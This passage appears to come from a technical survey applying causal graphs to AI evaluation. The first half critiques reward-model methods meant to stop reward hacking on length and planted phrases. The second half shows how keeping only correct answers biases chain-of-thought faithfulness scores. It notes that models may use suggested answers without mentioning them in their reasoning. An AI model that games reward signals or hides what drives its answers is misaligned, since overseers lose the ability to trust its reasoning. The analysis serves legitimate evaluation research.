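The way the researchers built the data explains the result. They added the phrase to the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20% probability, so the label caused the attribute, and the label-conditional constraint was correct. The graph drawn for human raters did not describe this experiment. (The user's suggestion was also correct in every prompt, so the experiment measured reliance on a phrase, not agreement with false claims.)

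The label-conditional version also had the smallest bias in eight of nine tests on product and film reviews in which the researchers had linked positive ratings to a topic. However, its accuracy on film reviews that mention the topic averaged 58%, compared with 74% for the standard reward model. With two classes, accuracy this low suggests that the model had partly collapsed, which by itself would reduce the measured bias.

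For length, both versions compared favourably with a standard reward model with a simple length penalty. A stronger maximum mean discrepancy penalty moved shorter answers up the ranking. If longer answers tend to be better in those data, some of those shorter answers moved above better ones.

### Methods that do not name the attribute

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) does not require the developer to list the artifacts. The network splits its representation into a "causal" part, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. Adversarial training is meant to remove information about the preference from the non-causal part. A bottleneck limits the information in the causal part, and a decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts.

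The reward is meant to be independent of the non-causal part, but the graph does not imply this. Both parts come from the same text, so the path non-causal part ← text → causal part → reward stays open even without a direct arrow from the non-causal part to the reward. In practice, the training data also does not mark length as unwanted. If length predicts preferences in that data, the adversary pushes length out of the non-causal part, and keeping it in the causal part lowers the ordinary loss.

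The results are better than this reasoning suggests. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test pairs, 30% of both the preferred and the rejected answers had the phrase. The method's average accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with clean data, whereas the standard reward model lost 11.4 points. InfoRM, which has a bottleneck but no split, lost 4.0 points, so the bottleneck may provide most of the protection.

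Without the artificial phrase, accuracy was 85.6% on new mathematical data sets and 62.3% on new dialogue data sets, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for the standard reward model. In mathematics, the average reward hardly varied with length (a standard deviation of 0.03 across groups of answers of similar length). But Yang and colleagues measured this only on preferred answers, so it is a check within one label, not a test of marginal independence. The reward models used for comparison gave longer mathematical answers lower scores. The link between length and preference can therefore be positive in one task and negative in another, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

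In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead try to strengthen the influence of the prompt. In their graph, the prompt's intention and the artifacts both affect the answer, and the artifacts are independent of the prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer, using four answers per prompt so the artifacts tend to average out. A large reconstruction error indicates that the answer has strayed from the prompt, and the training method in effect subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

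The assumed independence is doubtful for length, since some prompts call for longer answers than others. Even if it held, subtracting an error unrelated to length would leave any existing preference for length in the reward. At most, the subtraction would make that preference less important relative to relevance.

The decoder's error was lower for the original answer than for a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but the error distinguished preferred from rejected answers only about half the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that the error adds information the labels lack. The result also does little to support their assumption that preferred answers usually follow the prompt's intention more closely. They switch off the error term where it strongly contradicts the raters, because a refusal to answer a harmful request looks off-topic.

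| Method | Independence it relies on | Does its graph imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | label and artifacts, given quality | yes, if raters ignore artifacts |
| *Beyond Reward Hacking* | reward and length | yes, if length and quality have no other link |
| *Beyond Reward Hacking*, label-conditional version | reward and length, given the label | no, but correct for the artificial phrase |
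| Yang and colleagues | reward and non-causal part | no |
| Lu and colleagues | artifacts and prompt | yes, by assumption, but doubtful for length |

Whichever method a developer uses, they can check the trained model directly, because the length of an answer is easy to change. They can pad held-out answers with empty sentences and measure how much each score rises.

### Reasoning tests that keep only correct answers

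Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether the reasoning drives the answer, evaluators can change a step and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Some evaluators keep only the items that the model originally answered correctly. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) reviewed 18 papers and found this restriction in individual analyses, including an analysis of answers to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition.

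The sample-selection variable S is 1 if the original answer is correct. *Reliance* means that the model uses its written reasoning on an item, and a *shortcut* is another route to the answer, such as a hint in the question. *Compliance* means that the answer changes as it should after the edit. The main arrows in Pan and Pan's graph are

reliance → S ← shortcut, reliance → compliance, S ← difficulty → compliance

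S is a collider between reliance and shortcut. Suppose the model relies on its reasoning for half of the items and, independently, has a shortcut for half, and that it answers correctly exactly when at least one of these holds. Keeping only the correct answers then links reliance and shortcut, just as recording only tosses with at least one head linked the two coins. If the model complies exactly when it relies on its reasoning, the compliance rate is 50% over all items and 67% over the correct ones.

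The filter would inflate the score even without shortcuts. Only items with reliance would then have correct answers, and the compliance rate among them would be 100%. This happens because reliance is a common cause of correctness and compliance, so the path S ← reliance → compliance is open whether or not shortcuts exist. Pan and Pan prove that, in this simple model, more shortcuts make the gap smaller.

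The filter can reverse the ranking of two models. In one of their calculations, a model with 45% reliance scores 50% after filtering, while a model with 70% reliance scores 31%. This reversal requires reasoning without a shortcut to give a correct answer on only one item in a thousand. When they raised that rate to one in ten, only 3 of 39,999 combinations of reliance and shortcut rates produced a reversal.

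Item difficulty is a separate confounder. Harder items have fewer correct answers and may also have less compliance, so keeping the correct answers keeps the easier items. Whatever the cause, the size of the gap is

compliance rate among correct items − compliance rate among all items = Cov(compliance, S) / P(S = 1)

The first rate is E[compliance × S] / P(S = 1), and subtracting E[compliance] gives the right-hand side. This is algebra, so it holds for every causal graph and cannot show which path produced the gap.

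### What the experiment measured

Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems made of linked operations on whole numbers. A program calculated the correct answer after each edit, so they could also score compliance on items the model had originally answered incorrectly. In their largest run, they gave 1,000 problems to GLM-5.3.

| Original answer | Complied | Did not comply | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
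| correct | 299 | 216 | 58.1% |
| incorrect | 208 | 277 | 42.9% |
| all | 507 | 493 | 50.7% |

Keeping only the correct answers raised the score by 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). In three smaller runs with other models, the gaps were 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant (p = 0.046). Across all four runs, the odds of compliance were 1.7 times as high for items with a correct original answer.

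Pan and Pan grouped the problems by number of operations to examine difficulty. For GLM-5.3, differences between the groups accounted for 3.1 of the 7.4 points, and 4.2 points remained within groups. But the number of operations is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Compliance was 32% with seven operations and 55% with eleven. The remaining gap could come from reliance, difficulty that the count doesn't capture, or something else.

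The edit limits what the experiment can show about reasoning. Pan and Pan changed a value in the problem and had the model solve the new version from the beginning, rather than editing the reasoning it had written. Compliance therefore meant solving the edited problem correctly, so general skill at arithmetic would raise both compliance and correctness. The gap shows that the filter changes the score, but the score is at best an indirect measure of reliance.

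The experiment could not test the collider. Pan and Pan included suggested answers in the problems and found that the model did not use them when the wording was neutral. But their detector counted a suggestion as used only if the model's answer matched it and either the reasoning mentioned it or the answer was wrong. Since 72% of the suggestions were correct, the model could have used many of them undetected by not mentioning them in its reasoning.

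In separate small tests with more forceful wording, the filter's effect depended on whether the shortcut gave the right answer. GLM-5.3 used a suggestion in 5 of 50 problems. All five suggestions were correct, so the filter kept these items. When instructed to rely on a wrong value, DeepSeek-v4-pro did so in all 12 cases, and the filter would remove them all.

The results are also limited to arithmetic. Pan and Pan tried logic circuits too, but GLM-5.3 answered 99.5% of those problems correctly, so there was almost nothing to filter out.

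### What an evaluator should report

Pan and Pan recommend scoring every item if compliance can be measured for incorrect answers, and otherwise stating that the score applies only to correct ones. The four counts in the table above are more informative than either score, because readers can calculate both scores and the accuracy from them. The counts also keep the incorrect items separate, which helps because compliance on those items is hard to interpret. That compliance ranged from 38% to 51% across the four models, and some of it may be coincidence.

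An evaluator comparing two models should use the same full set of items for both. Filtering by correctness selects different items for each model. Restricting the comparison to items that both models answered correctly gives them a common set, but the items are still selected by correctness.

For most questions in ordinary language, nobody can calculate what the answer should be after an edit, so compliance on the incorrect items may remain unknown. Reporting the accuracy still puts limits on the compliance rate over all items. If a share p of the answers is correct and the compliance rate among them is f, the overall rate lies between pf and pf + (1 − p). For GLM-5.3 these limits are 30% and 78%, which are too far apart to be of much use. With the same f and an accuracy of 95%, they would be 55% and 60%.
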